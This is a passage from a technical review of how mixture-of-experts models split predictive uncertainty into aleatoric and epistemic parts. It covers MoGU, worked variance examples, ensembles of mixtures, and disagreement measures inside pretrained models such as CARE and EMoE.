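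*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) notes that networks mostly extrapolate in straight lines. Suppose the hottest day in a load forecaster's record reached 30°C. Two networks could fit that record equally well, both with a raw variance-head output $z$ of zero at 30°C, and still extrapolate differently. If $z$ rises by 1 for every further degree in one network and falls by 1 in the other, their variances at 37.7°C are 7.7 GW² and 0.0005 GW².

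*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) makes a similar point with a continuous version of the problem, in which training penalizes mean and variance functions that change sharply. The equations for the best solution divide the penalty terms by the density of the data, so where data are sparse, the variance depends mostly on the penalty and little on the outcomes.

Detlefsen and colleagues tested this on 500 points from a wavy curve whose noise grew from left to right. The network's mean was almost perfect within the range of the data. The predicted variance was too small there, and did not rise outside the range, where the mean was poor. Their solution measures the distance from an input to a set of points that represent the training data, and moves the variance towards a preset value as the distance grows. This warns of poor predictions far from the data, but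 someone has to choose the preset value, and the added uncertainty appears in the "aleatoric" term even though it comes from a lack of data.

### MoGU: variances in place of a gate

Aviv and colleagues' MoGU, short for "Mixture-of-Gaussians with Uncertainty-based Gating", relies on the experts' variances more than most mixtures do, because it computes the weights from them. Each expert is a complete forecasting model with an added variance head, a small network with one hidden layer that outputs a separate variance for every variable and every future time step. The weight of expert $i$ is

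$$w_i=\frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Training minimizes the weighted sum of the experts' individual Gaussian losses. Since the weights depend on the variances, training can lower the total loss by raising the variance of an expert with a poor forecast, which reduces that expert's weight, unless the implementation prevents this.

With these weights, the within-expert term simplifies. Each product $w_i\sigma_i^2$ equals $1/\sum_j\sigma_j^{-2}$, and there are $k$ of them, so

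$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{k}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the variances. For variances of 4 and 1 it is 1.6.

Aviv and colleagues justify the weights by treating the forecasts as independent noisy readings of a single true value, like several thermometers in one room. The most likely true value is then the average of the forecasts weighted by $1/\sigma_i^2$. But under the same assumption, this average has variance $1/\sum_j\sigma_j^{-2}$, which is $k$ times smaller than the harmonic mean of the variances. For variances of 4 and 1, the variance of the average is 0.8.

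The harmonic mean is the more sensible of the two as an estimate of noise, because ten experts with variances of 5 should not reduce the randomness in tomorrow's load to 0.5. But this means that the experts can't be treated as independent measurements, since the same random outcome affects all their errors. Using $\sigma_i^2$ both to weight the experts and to estimate noise also creates a conflict. For any given input, the noise is the same for every expert, so if the variances measured only noise, they would all be equal and the weights would carry no information. The weights can favour better experts only if the variances also reflect the experts' own errors, and then the average variance is not purely aleatoric.

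Unconstrained variances are a greater risk here than in a mixture with a separate gate. For the heatwave forecasts of 39, 44 and 50 GW, each with a variance of 1, the weights are equal, the between-expert term is 20.2 and the total variance is 21.2. If the first expert's variance happens to extrapolate to 0.01 instead, that expert gets 98% of the weight and the total variance falls to 1.4, which removes nearly all of the warning that the forecast is uncertain.

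### How well MoGU forecasts

Aviv and colleagues tested MoGU on eight data sets: four from electricity transformers and one each on electricity consumption, weather, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. For the experts, they used three existing designs, or backbones, which were the transformers iTransformer and PatchTST and the simpler DLinear. They mainly compared MoGU with an ordinary mixture that had a learned gate and no variances. Both mixtures had three experts.

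MoGU had the lower squared error in 37 of 56 comparisons across the two transformer backbones, seven of the data sets and four forecast horizons. It had the higher error in 17 and tied in two. On exchange rates, tested at one horizon, its error was lower with all three backbones. The gains were usually small. On ETTh1, a data set from electricity transformers, the average squared error over five training runs fell from 0.395 to 0.382, and the results varied less between runs. On electricity consumption, the data set closest to load forecasting, MoGU had the higher error in all eight comparisons.

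It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the new weights. When Aviv and colleagues added variances to the ordinary mixture but kept the learned gate, the squared error on ETTh1 with iTransformer fell from 0.393 to 0.387. Replacing the gate then reduced it to 0.380. With PatchTST on the same data, both versions with variances did worse than the ordinary mixture.

MoGU's average weights on ETTh1 were 33.2%, 33.8% and 33.0%, and they varied by less than one percentage point across the test set. Aviv and colleagues present this as evidence that no expert dominated. The weights do show that, but they also mean that the three variances were almost identical for nearly every input and that the forecast was close to a plain average. On ETTm2, another of the transformer data sets, the weights were less even, at about 30%, 43% and 27%.

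They also compared the weighted-sum loss with one that scores the mixture as a whole. On ETTh2, the weighted-sum loss gave a lower squared error at three of the four horizons (0.283 against 0.304 at 96 steps, the shortest) and tied at the longest. The choice of loss matters more for disagreement than for accuracy because it affects whether the experts learn the same task.

### Interval widths and correlations as tests

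To test the variances, Aviv and colleagues used conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the width of forecast intervals from a model's past errors. Their version divides the size of each recent error by the standard deviation $\sigma$ predicted for that case, and finds the number $q$ that 90% of these ratios do not exceed. The interval around the next forecast $\hat y$ is then $\hat y\pm q\sigma$. For a model that predicts no variance, the method uses the error sizes directly, so the interval's width does not depend on the input. Standard conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if past and future cases are interchangeable, which is rarely true of time series, so they kept recomputing $q$ from the latest 1,000 errors as forecasting continued.

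Since every method is designed for 90% coverage, narrower intervals are better. The table gives average interval widths on the two data sets tested, in the data's standardized units. Actual coverage was between 89.8% and 90.9% in every case.

| Model | ETTh1 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|
| MoGU | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| Mixture with variances and a learned gate | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Single network with a variance | 1.84 | 1.58 |
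| Ordinary mixture, no variance | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| Single network, no variance | 2.01 | 1.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a variance at all. On ETTh1, adding a variance head to a single network narrows the intervals by 0.17, and replacing that network with MoGU narrows them by another 0.04. A single network has no between-expert term, so disagreement can contribute only to the second, smaller reduction, and the mixture's more accurate forecasts may account for some of that.

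Like coverage, the interval widths depend only on the total variance, so they cannot test how it is split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Conformal prediction does not test the size of the total either. If a model's standard deviations are all ten times too large, $q$ is ten times smaller and the intervals are the same. A model does better on this test if it predicts larger variances where its errors are relatively large. That is useful to a grid operator, but it does not identify the cause of the errors.

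Correlation with error looks more promising, because one can compute it for each term separately. The aleatoric term had the higher linear correlation in seven of Aviv and colleagues' eight comparisons. The total's correlation was always within 0.01 of the aleatoric term's, which suggests that disagreement contributed little to the total. By rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, the epistemic term did better in three of the eight comparisons, including 0.25 against 0.11 on ETTm2 with PatchTST.

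Aviv and colleagues suggest that the aleatoric term correlates better with error because it identifies points where irreducible randomness makes forecasting hard. Absorbed error would produce the same pattern. For example, if the noise variance is 1 on two kinds of day, and the forecast is right on average on the first kind but off by 2 on the second, the expected squared errors are 1 and 5. A perfect estimate of the noise is 1 on both kinds of day, so it has no correlation with the error. A variance head that absorbs the model's mistakes outputs 1 and 5, so it correlates better with the error because it overestimates the noise on the second kind of day.

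The molecular experiments come close to a direct test of the two explanations. When Tolloso and colleagues trained networks only on the more compute-intensive calculations, the average predicted variance ranked the errors better than disagreement did on all four test sets, much as in MoGU. Randomness in the labels cannot explain this, because there was none. When the networks were first trained on the less compute-intensive calculations, disagreement ranked the errors as well as the average variance or better on three of the four test sets. So which term predicts error better can depend on how the model was trained, even when the noise stays the same.

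Tolloso and colleagues also checked whether the variances were the right size, which correlation does not measure. On configurations with higher energies than any in training, the total variance ranked the errors better than on familiar configurations, but its calibration error was about four times as high, or seven times for the networks with the extra training. They require only the total to be calibrated. The total is the sum of the two terms, so if it matches the squared error, neither term can match that error alone unless the other is zero. A forecaster can therefore check the total against observed errors, but those errors do not determine how much of it belongs in each term.

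## What disagreement between experts measures

The between-expert term is the same whatever causes the gap between the experts' forecasts, so what it measures depends on how training made the experts differ.

### Models trained separately

The case for interpreting disagreement as ignorance comes from deep ensembles, whose members agree where data are plentiful and can diverge where they are scarce. Each member is trained to predict every outcome, so where data are plentiful, a member that strays from the average outcome has a higher loss. Where data are scarce, many different functions have about the same loss, and the random initialization largely determines which one a member learns. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), a paper on forecasting in Earth science, applies the variance formula to an ensemble on this basis and calls the variance of the members' means epistemic.

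*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that should fall to zero with unlimited data, provided that the model can represent the true distribution and the learning method is guaranteed to find it. Disagreement in an ensemble of flexible models should roughly pass a test based on this definition.

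Disagreement can miss some of the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the data contain ten outcomes for some input, and the noise variance is 1. Two models that both learn the average of those outcomes agree perfectly, but the average differs from the true mean by a random error with a variance of 0.1. That error would appear as disagreement only if the models trained on different samples.

### Experts that share a gate

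The experts in a mixture train together, and the gate affects what each one learns. An expert with a weight of 0.05 on summer days gets roughly a twentieth of the correction for its summer errors that it would get at full weight. If it is too small to fit the whole year, it will fit winter well and summer badly, which adds little to the mixture's error. More summers of data may not remove its disagreement with the expert that the gate favors in summer, because only that expert was trained to fit summer well.

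The gate also controls how much the experts' disagreement counts at each input. For example, a model might have a cool-weather expert and a warm-weather expert, with a gate whose two scores are equal at 20°C and move apart by 0.5 for every degree above that. At 20°C the weights are equal, so if the forecasts are 4 GW apart, the between-expert term is 4 GW², even if the record contains thousands of such hours. At 37.7°C, the peak of the British heatwave, the scores differ by 8.85 and the warm-weather expert has 99.99% of the weight. Even if the forecasts are now 10 GW apart, the term is only 0.014 GW², compared with 25 GW² if the experts were weighted equally, as in an ensemble.

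With a softmax gate and linear scores, the product of two experts' gate weights shrinks exponentially as their scores move apart, while the squared gap between their linear forecasts grows only quadratically. The measured disagreement is the product of these two quantities, so it tends to zero far from the data, where epistemic uncertainty is usually greatest.

In *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study this kind of gate with Gaussian experts, assuming that a mixture of the same form generated the data. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the distribution of the data completely determines the experts. It does not fully determine the gate's parameters, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. They also prove that the posterior converges to the true parameters as data accumulate. Posterior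 uncertainty about the experts therefore disappears, while the differences between the learned experts approach those between the true experts. If the true experts have different means, the between-expert term fails Goring and colleagues' test even with a correct model, exact inference and unlimited data.

### Two clusters and two losses

Experts can also divide up different outcomes for the same input. Suppose a grid serves one enormous factory that runs on half of all days, and the forecaster has no information about which. Measured from the average load, outcomes cluster equally around +1 and −1 GW, with a noise variance of 0.01 around each. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1.01. A forecaster with unlimited data of this kind has nothing left to learn, so all 1.01 is aleatoric. (The factory's schedule would settle the matter, but that is a new input and not more of the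 same data.)

Now train a mixture of two experts on these data. The mixture likelihood scores the whole weighted distribution:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}=-\log\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2),$$

where $\mathcal N(y;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$ is the probability density that expert $i$ gives to the outcome. The loss is low as long as one expert with a reasonable weight made the outcome probable. In the derivatives, each expert's correction is multiplied by its share of the responsibility for the outcome,

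$$r_i=\frac{w_i\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}.$$

Suppose the two experts start with means of 0.5 and −0.5, variances of 0.5 and equal weights. An outcome of +1 is 7.4 times as probable under the first expert as under the second, so the first expert gets 88% of the correction for that outcome and only 12% for an outcome of −1. With those shares, its best mean is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Moving the mean there makes the shares more unequal. Refitting the means and variances and recomputing the shares raises the first expert's mean to 0.94 and then to 1.00. Each expert ends up fitting one of the two clusters, with a variance of 0.01.

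The weighted-sum loss adds up the experts' individual Gaussian losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal L(y;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

Here each expert's loss is weighted only by the gate, whose weights depend on the input and not on the outcome. Every expert with nonzero weight therefore contributes to the loss on every outcome. An expert with a mean of +1 and a variance of 0.01 would miss half of the outcomes by about 20 standard deviations, for an average loss of 98. A mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01 give the lowest possible average loss, 0.5, so both experts converge to these values.

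| | Mixture likelihood | Weighted-sum loss | Correct split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' means | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | |
| Experts' variances | 0.01 each | 1.01 each | |
| Within experts ("aleatoric") | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Between experts ("epistemic") | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variance | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Both cases have the same data, number of experts and total variance, but with the mixture likelihood, the usual interpretation attributes 99% of that variance to epistemic uncertainty.

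The loss that produces the wrong labels also produces the better forecast. The average of $\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}$ is −1.1 for the experts at +1 and −1, lower than the 0.5 for the two experts at 0. Those two assign the highest density to a load of exactly 0, which almost never occurs. Goring and colleagues object to variance as a summary of two-peaked outcomes for much the same reason. In this example, the band within one standard deviation of the mean is 2 GW wide and contains 52% of outcomes, while two bands of 0.2 GW, one around each cluster, contain 68%.

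For any given set of experts and weights, the weighted-sum loss is at least as high as the negative log of the mixture likelihood, because the average of negative logarithms is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the average. Aviv and colleagues chose the weighted-sum loss for MoGU and credit its results to "a stricter constraint on expert learning". The constraint also makes their interpretation of disagreement more plausible, since it gives every expert the same target, as in an ensemble.

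### One draw or many

In the lottery used to derive the variance formula, the first draw picks an expert. Whether disagreement counts as ignorance depends on how often this draw takes place. If it takes place once, and the chosen expert then generates all the data, the probability of the outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_N$ is

$$\sum_i w_i\prod_{n} p_i(y_n).$$

If it takes place again for every outcome, the probability is

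$$\prod_{n}\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_n).$$

If the expert in the factory example were drawn only once, the factory would either always run or never run. One observed load near +1 would then be about $e^{200}$ times as probable under one expert as under the other, so updating the weights would end the disagreement, which was due to ignorance. When an expert is drawn again for each outcome, the weights are still one half after a million outcomes.

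The mixture likelihood assumes that an expert is drawn anew for each observation. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses separate variables for the hypothesis, $Z$, and the noise, $\epsilon$, and counts only variation across $Z$ as epistemic. In a mixture that has fitted the two clusters, the choice of expert is part of $\epsilon$.

Choi and colleagues trained their network with the mixture likelihood and still called the spread of its means epistemic, although one of their own examples goes against this. A driver who comes up behind another car, with both sides open, can reasonably steer left or right, and they describe this as high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. But a network that had learned both manoeuvres would probably represent each with its own component, and their formula would count the gap between the two means as epistemic.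 (Their synthetic tests address a separate question, whether the spread also grows when data are missing.) *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) nevertheless adopted the interpretation unchanged for autonomous vehicles.

Other papers that use the same kind of network take the opposite view. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (2021) classes outcome distributions with several peaks as a special kind of aleatoric uncertainty. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of three equally weighted components at +0.8, 0 and −0.8, and interprets them as three equally valid possibilities. This view seems right for a network trained with the mixture likelihood on plentiful data. With little data, the components may also be in the wrong places, and the between-expert term then combines ambiguity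 and ignorance in unknown proportions.

### Experts as alternative answers

In *Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) build a mixture in which disagreement between experts represents ambiguity in the data. Their main task is to mark the pixels of a lung scan that belong to a nodule. The data come from 1,018 chest scans, each annotated by four radiologists, who sometimes disagree about whether there is a nodule at all. Each expert in the model represents one way of annotating the image, and its weight is the probability that an annotator would do it that way. Each expert also receives random numbers that vary the details, such as the exact outline. The variation between experts and the variation within each expert are both meant to be aleatoric.

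What disagreement between experts measures depends on the training loss, which lets the experts specialise. By the end of training, the loss matches each annotation to the nearest prediction and penalises only the distance between the two. An expert is therefore not penalised for annotations that another expert matches better. The gate learns to predict the share of annotations matched to each expert.

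When Gao and colleagues instead computed a loss over every pair of prediction and annotation, the model tended to predict an averaged mask, as in the two-cluster example. The distance between its distribution of masks and the radiologists' rose from 0.218 to 0.533.

Gao and colleagues also ran a test with known ambiguity. In photographs of streets, they randomly relabelled five classes of object, such as "car" and "road", with fixed probabilities, so each image had 32 valid labellings. They trained 35 experts and could match 32 of them to the valid labellings, with well-calibrated weights. The other three had relatively small weights. Disagreement between the experts here is almost all aleatoric, because it comes from the random relabelling.

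An experiment on the lung scans tested whether the spread of predictions depended on the amount of training data. Cutting the training set to a quarter of its size, about 2,300 images, raised the average dissimilarity between sampled masks only from 0.501 to 0.509, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The paper concludes that the spread contains almost no epistemic uncertainty.

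The steady spread alone is weak evidence for this, since the spread would also be steady in a mixture that could not represent epistemic uncertainty. The distance from the radiologists' annotations also hardly changed, at 0.226 against 0.218, which is better evidence because it indicates that the model had already learned most of what it could with the smaller data set. But all of these test images resembled the training images. The experts would still produce a set of alternatives for a scan from an unfamiliar machine, and nothing in the method ensures that their spread would show how unreliable those alternatives were.

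The approach also assumes that differences between annotators reflect the image rather than carelessness. This assumption is reasonable here because the radiologists could revise their work after seeing the others' anonymized annotations.

### Disagreement about probabilities

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, divide uncertainty differently again. Their classifier, MoDEX (Mixture of Dirichlet Experts), has one expert per class, each like an advocate arguing for one verdict. Each expert outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its parameters work like counts of evidence. Counts of 9 and 1 for two classes give average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and larger counts in the same ratio give a narrower distribution around those averages.

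All the experts share the same base counts $\alpha(x)$, and expert $k$ adds an extra amount $\tau_k(x)$ to its own class. If $\pi$ denotes the class probabilities and $\mu^{(k)}$ their average according to expert $k$, the epistemic uncertainty is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\lVert\mu^{(k)}-\bar\mu\rVert^2}_{\text{between experts}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\sum_j \operatorname{Var}_k(\pi_j)}_{\text{within experts}},$$

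where $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average of the $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\operatorname{Var}_k$ is the variance under expert $k$'s distribution. So in MoDEX the within-expert part is epistemic too. That is consistent, because it measures how unsure an expert is about the probabilities and not how much the outcomes vary. The aleatoric measure is the entropy of $\bar\mu$, which in the usual entropy split is the total.

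In an example with two classes and two equally weighted experts, each class has a base count of 1, and each expert adds 8 to the count for its own class. The experts' average probabilities for the first class are 0.9 and 0.1. The between-expert part is 0.32, the within-expert part is 0.016, and the aleatoric measure is at its maximum of 0.693 nats.

This interpretation requires disagreement between the experts to fade as evidence accumulates, which the training loss does not guarantee. Suppose each of two classes is correct half the time for some input, and data are unlimited. The three terms of the loss push the average prediction towards fifty-fifty, the weights towards one half each, and the two extra counts towards equality. All three terms are then at their minimum whatever the size of the counts. With an extra count of 8, base counts of 1 give an epistemic uncertainty of 0.336, while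 base counts of 100 give about 0.003. The loss is the same in both cases, so the model's epistemic uncertainty for this input depends on how the network generalizes from other inputs.

The measure helps detect unfamiliar images. Yoon and Kim trained MoDEX on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the epistemic score to pick out photographs of house numbers. MoDEX scored 91.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection, against 91.2 for the best earlier method they tested. When some classes had very few training examples, the scores were 72.1 and 62.6, respectively. But they expect MoDEX to spread its weight over several experts when an input is either ambiguous or unfamiliar, which tends to raise the between-expert part in both cases. They also mention doubts raised in recent work about whether a model can learn meaningful epistemic uncertainty when each training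 input has a single label.

### Expert collapse and duplicate experts

MoDEX's experts always disagree to some extent because each favours its own class. In other mixtures, disagreement can disappear for reasons that have little to do with the model's epistemic uncertainty.

In expert collapse, the gate comes to rely on a single expert. The weighted-sum loss makes this more likely when the gate is a separate network. For any input, the loss is linear in the weights, so it is lowest when all the weight goes to the expert with the lowest expected loss. An expert with a small early advantage gets more weight, so it learns faster and its advantage grows. When nearly all the weight is on one expert, the between-expert term is close to zero.

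Collapse also occurs with losses that score the whole distribution. In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Multi-Expert Interval Targets*, Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used such a loss to train mixtures with two, three and four components to estimate sea-ice cover. The effective number of components was about 1.1 in each case. One common way to calculate this number is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which gives about 1.1 for weights of 0.95 and 0.05. With those weights, a given gap between two forecasts contributes about a fifth as much variance as it would with equal weights.

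Penalties for uneven expert use counteract collapse, but they can also force the gate to give weight to an expert that predicts badly for the input. This raises the between-expert term even when the data are unchanged.

Experts can also become copies of one another. MoGU's nearly even weights rule out a single dominant expert, but three identical experts would also have even weights and zero disagreement. Gao and colleagues found duplicates when they used more experts than the data had distinct answers. On the lung scans, performance generally improved up to about 15 experts and was worse with 20 or 30. They attribute this decline to near-identical experts making it hard to train a stable gate.

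### Ensembles of whole mixtures

If disagreement inside a mixture can be ambiguity, a natural remedy is to look for ignorance somewhere else. Train $R$ complete mixtures independently, each with its own gate, and compare their combined forecasts. Let $w_{ri}$, $\mu_{ri}$ and $\sigma_{ri}^2$ be the weight, mean and variance of expert $i$ in mixture $r$, let $\hat y_r$ be that mixture's combined forecast, and let $\bar y$ be the average of the $\hat y_r$. Applying the law of total variance twice, as Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues do, gives

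$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac1R\sum_r\sum_i w_{ri}\sigma_{ri}^2}_{\text{within experts}}+\underbrace{\frac1R\sum_r\sum_i w_{ri}(\mu_{ri}-\hat y_r)^2}_{\text{between experts}}+\underbrace{\frac1R\sum_r(\hat y_r-\bar y)^2}_{\text{between mixtures}}.$$

Only the last term is interpreted as epistemic. In the factory example, each mixture finds the two clusters independently, and the terms are 0.01, 1 and 0, which is correct. The expert at +1 can come first in one mixture and second in another without changing the terms, because the formula never compares individual experts across mixtures. If three mixtures had the same two-cluster structure in a heatwave but combined forecasts of 42, 45 and 48 GW, the terms would be 0.01, 1 and 6.

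This takes considerable computation, because five mixtures of three experts contain fifteen forecasting models, and all of them have to run for every forecast unless the gates are sparse. With few mixtures, the last term is also a noisy estimate and too small on average. Its expected value with $R$ mixtures is $(R-1)/R$ times the true variance between training runs, so the three mixtures that Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues trained capture only two thirds of it on average.

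How well the remedy works depends on what the experts inside each mixture have learned. Suppose they behave like members of an ensemble, as the weighted-sum loss encourages, and their forecasts vary independently with variance $v$. If each mixture averages $K$ experts with equal weights, the variance between the mixtures' combined forecasts is only $v/K$. The remaining $v(K-1)/K$ appears as variance between experts within a mixture, which is counted as aleatoric. With four experts, three quarters of the epistemic variance is misclassified this way.

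*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves a related result for mutual information. When every member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, the disagreement between members shrinks to zero as the members grow. The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The predictions of forests with more trees agree more closely, even though the training data are the same. The remedy is therefore best suited to mixtures whose experts have specialised in different outcomes.

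The variance between mixtures can miss their disagreement when outcomes form clusters, because it compares only the mixtures' means. If one mixture puts the clusters at ±1 and another at ±2, both have a mean of 0, so the variance between mixtures is zero and their disagreement about the clusters is counted in the between-expert term. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* says that variance can be an incomplete summary of such outcomes and also gives an entropy-based version. In this example, a single outcome would almost always identify the mixture it came from, so the mutual information between mixture and outcome is close to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally weighted mixtures.

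Comparing mixtures cannot reveal an error that they all share. The combined forecast from training run $r$ is $\hat y_r=f+b+d_r$, where $f$ is the true average outcome, $b$ is the shared bias and $d_r$ is the deviation specific to that run. The bias cancels when one forecast is subtracted from another. If $b$ is 3 GW and the deviations have a variance of 0.25 GW², the variance between three mixtures will be about 0.17 GW² on average, while the expected squared error of their average forecast is about 9.1 GW².

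Mixtures with the same design and training data probably share much of their bias. Jiménez and colleagues note that the priors in Bayesian networks and the regularization in dropout and bootstrap ensembles also bias predictions. In Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues' sea-ice tests, the variance between mixtures tracked the forecast error in one version of the model but barely tracked it in another, where the mixtures had converged. Mixtures with different designs would probably share less bias, but if none of them had been trained on data from a heatwave, their predictions for one could still all be wrong in the same direction.

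## Disagreement and routing inside large pre-trained models

Few researchers have the compute to train several large mixture-of-experts models, but measuring how existing experts differ takes less. Some of these experts are complete models trained for another purpose. Others are in hidden layers and predict neither an outcome nor a variance, so researchers can measure their disagreement but not their per-expert variance.

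### Complete experts with different histories

Pavlitska and colleagues used two experts, each a complete model that assigns a class, such as "road" or "car", to every pixel of a street-scene photograph. They trained one on 6,132 urban images and the other on the same number of motorway images, all from the driving data set A2D2. They then froze both experts and trained only a gate (in some versions with one further layer) on the two sets combined. To test the models on unfamiliar scenes, they used 1,421 "ambiguous" images from A2D2, of a kind absent from training.

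These experts output class probabilities, so the entropy split applies. Pavlitska and colleagues computed four quantities:

- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is the total in the entropy split.
- Mutual information is the part of that total due to differences between the predictions.
- Expert variance is the average squared gap between each expert's probability and the mixture's.
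- Gate entropy, $-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$, depends only on the gate's weights.

Expert variance resembles the between-expert term, but it weights every expert equally. If the two experts assign "road" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both measures are 0.16 when the gate weights are equal. With gate weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the between-expert term falls to 0.006, while expert variance rises to 0.31, because the mixture's prediction is now close to the first expert's and far from the second's. An urban expert that the gate correctly gives almost no weight on a motorway can therefore account for nearly all of the expert variance.

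Pavlitska and colleagues saw extra uncertainty near the edge of the motorway and interpreted it as epistemic. It may only reflect what the urban expert never learned, even though the mixture as a whole was trained on thousands of motorway images.

The best measure depended on the test. On the ambiguous scenes, predictive entropy was the most consistently calibrated, mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance was the worst. Pavlitska and colleagues also applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the familiar test images and checked whether high uncertainty coincided with errors. They divided each image into patches and counted the patches where the prediction was either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The table gives the resulting scores, in per cent, over a range of thresholds. The dropout network is a single model trained on both sets of images and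 run twice with random parts switched off.

| | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Expert variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout network | 87.6 | 84.8 | – |
| Plain average of the two experts | 79.5 | 78.0 | – |
| Mixture | 79.0 | 93.2 | 71.9 |

The mixture is the best of the three by mutual information and the worst by predictive entropy. Expert variance has the lowest score in the table, but it was the best of the mixture's measures in the plots against corruption severity. Calibration gave another ranking, and the plain average was often better calibrated than the mixture on corrupted images. But a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone should fail a calibration test, because the test also counts errors caused by noise.

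A second experiment used Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, and mixtures of two, five and ten experts. All the experts learned from the same kind of data but started from different initial weights, so they were closer to a deep ensemble. Adding experts brought no consistent gain:

| | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true regions, mixture | 0.628 | 0.627 | 0.635 |
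| Overlap with the true regions, plain average | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Calibration error of predictive entropy, mixture | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Calibration error of predictive entropy, plain average | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Calibration error of expert variance, mixture | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.040 |

The last row improved, but the largest calibration error in any confidence band rose from 0.434 to 0.496 for the same measure. The paper's abstract suggests that more experts can improve calibration, but these numbers only partly support that. The experts had not specialised, so the gate was choosing between similar experts, and a plain average did slightly better.

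For the plain average of two experts, all three calibration scores based on mutual information were 0.071. We would expect this if mutual information was close to zero at almost every pixel and 7.1% of the pixels were mislabelled, so the experts probably agreed on most of their mistakes.

### Vectors without variances

*Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (2021) distinguishes ensembles, which combine their members' predictions, from sparse mixtures, which combine activations, the numbers that pass between layers. These activations appeal to researchers because the model already computes them. For example, *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) looks in expert layers for signs that a language model is making things up.

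If hidden expert $i$ outputs the vector $e_i$, we can still compute the weighted variance of the vectors around their mean $\bar e=\sum_i w_ie_i$, but its units have no direct link to the outcome. For example, if the next step in the network is a matrix multiplication, multiplying every expert's output by 10 and dividing the matrix by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but increases the measured disagreement a hundredfold.

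*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* removes the scale by dividing by the average squared length of the vectors. Its method, called CARE, uses

$$D=\frac{\sum_i w_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2}{\sum_i w_i\lVert e_i\rVert^2}.$$

Here the weights cover only the experts chosen for the token and sum to 1. Rescaling no longer affects $D$, but $D$ still includes differences that may have no effect on later layers.

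The proof that this disagreement is epistemic expands the square in the numerator:

$$\sum_i w_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2=\sum_i w_i\lVert e_i\rVert^2-\lVert\bar e\rVert^2 .$$

This step is algebra and holds for any vectors, so the epistemic interpretation still depends on treating the experts as an ensemble. The proof does not show that the experts perform the same task or that their outputs would converge with more data.

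The first of these is doubtful because CARE adds its experts' weighted outputs to that of a frozen layer, so each expert can supply a different part of one correction. Suppose $k$ equally weighted experts output vectors of the same length at right angles to one another, as they would if each adjusted a separate feature. Then $D=1-1/k$, which is 0.5 for two experts and 0.75 for four. CARE starts adding experts when $D$ exceeds 0.55, so it would treat disagreement among four complementary experts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, however much data they were trained on. This case is fairly plausible because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

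In the experiments, $D$ was useful for detecting shifted inputs. The usual detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Disagreement alone scored 0.668, gate entropy alone 0.640, and the best blend of the two 0.671. But the shifted questions were harder, more ambiguous or both. Ambiguity is aleatoric, so detecting these questions cannot establish that $D$ measures ignorance. Accuracy was 53.7% with or without using disagreement to decide where to add experts.

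### Separate paths through an image generator

One way to discount differences that later layers ignore is to let those layers run before measuring anything. Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, did this with a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps, guided by a text prompt. Their main model was a ready-made type of mixture that combines four public image generators, tuned variously for photographs, anime and fantasy art. The method needs no training:

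1. Draw one pattern of starting noise and give it to the model with the prompt.
2. At the first expert layer, keep the four experts' outputs separate instead of combining them.
3. Run each output through the rest of the network as its own branch. Later expert layers combine their experts as usual within each branch.
4. During the first denoising step, record each branch's internal representation at the middle of the network, which consists of 81,920 numbers.
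5. Compute the variance of each number across the four branches, and average these variances.

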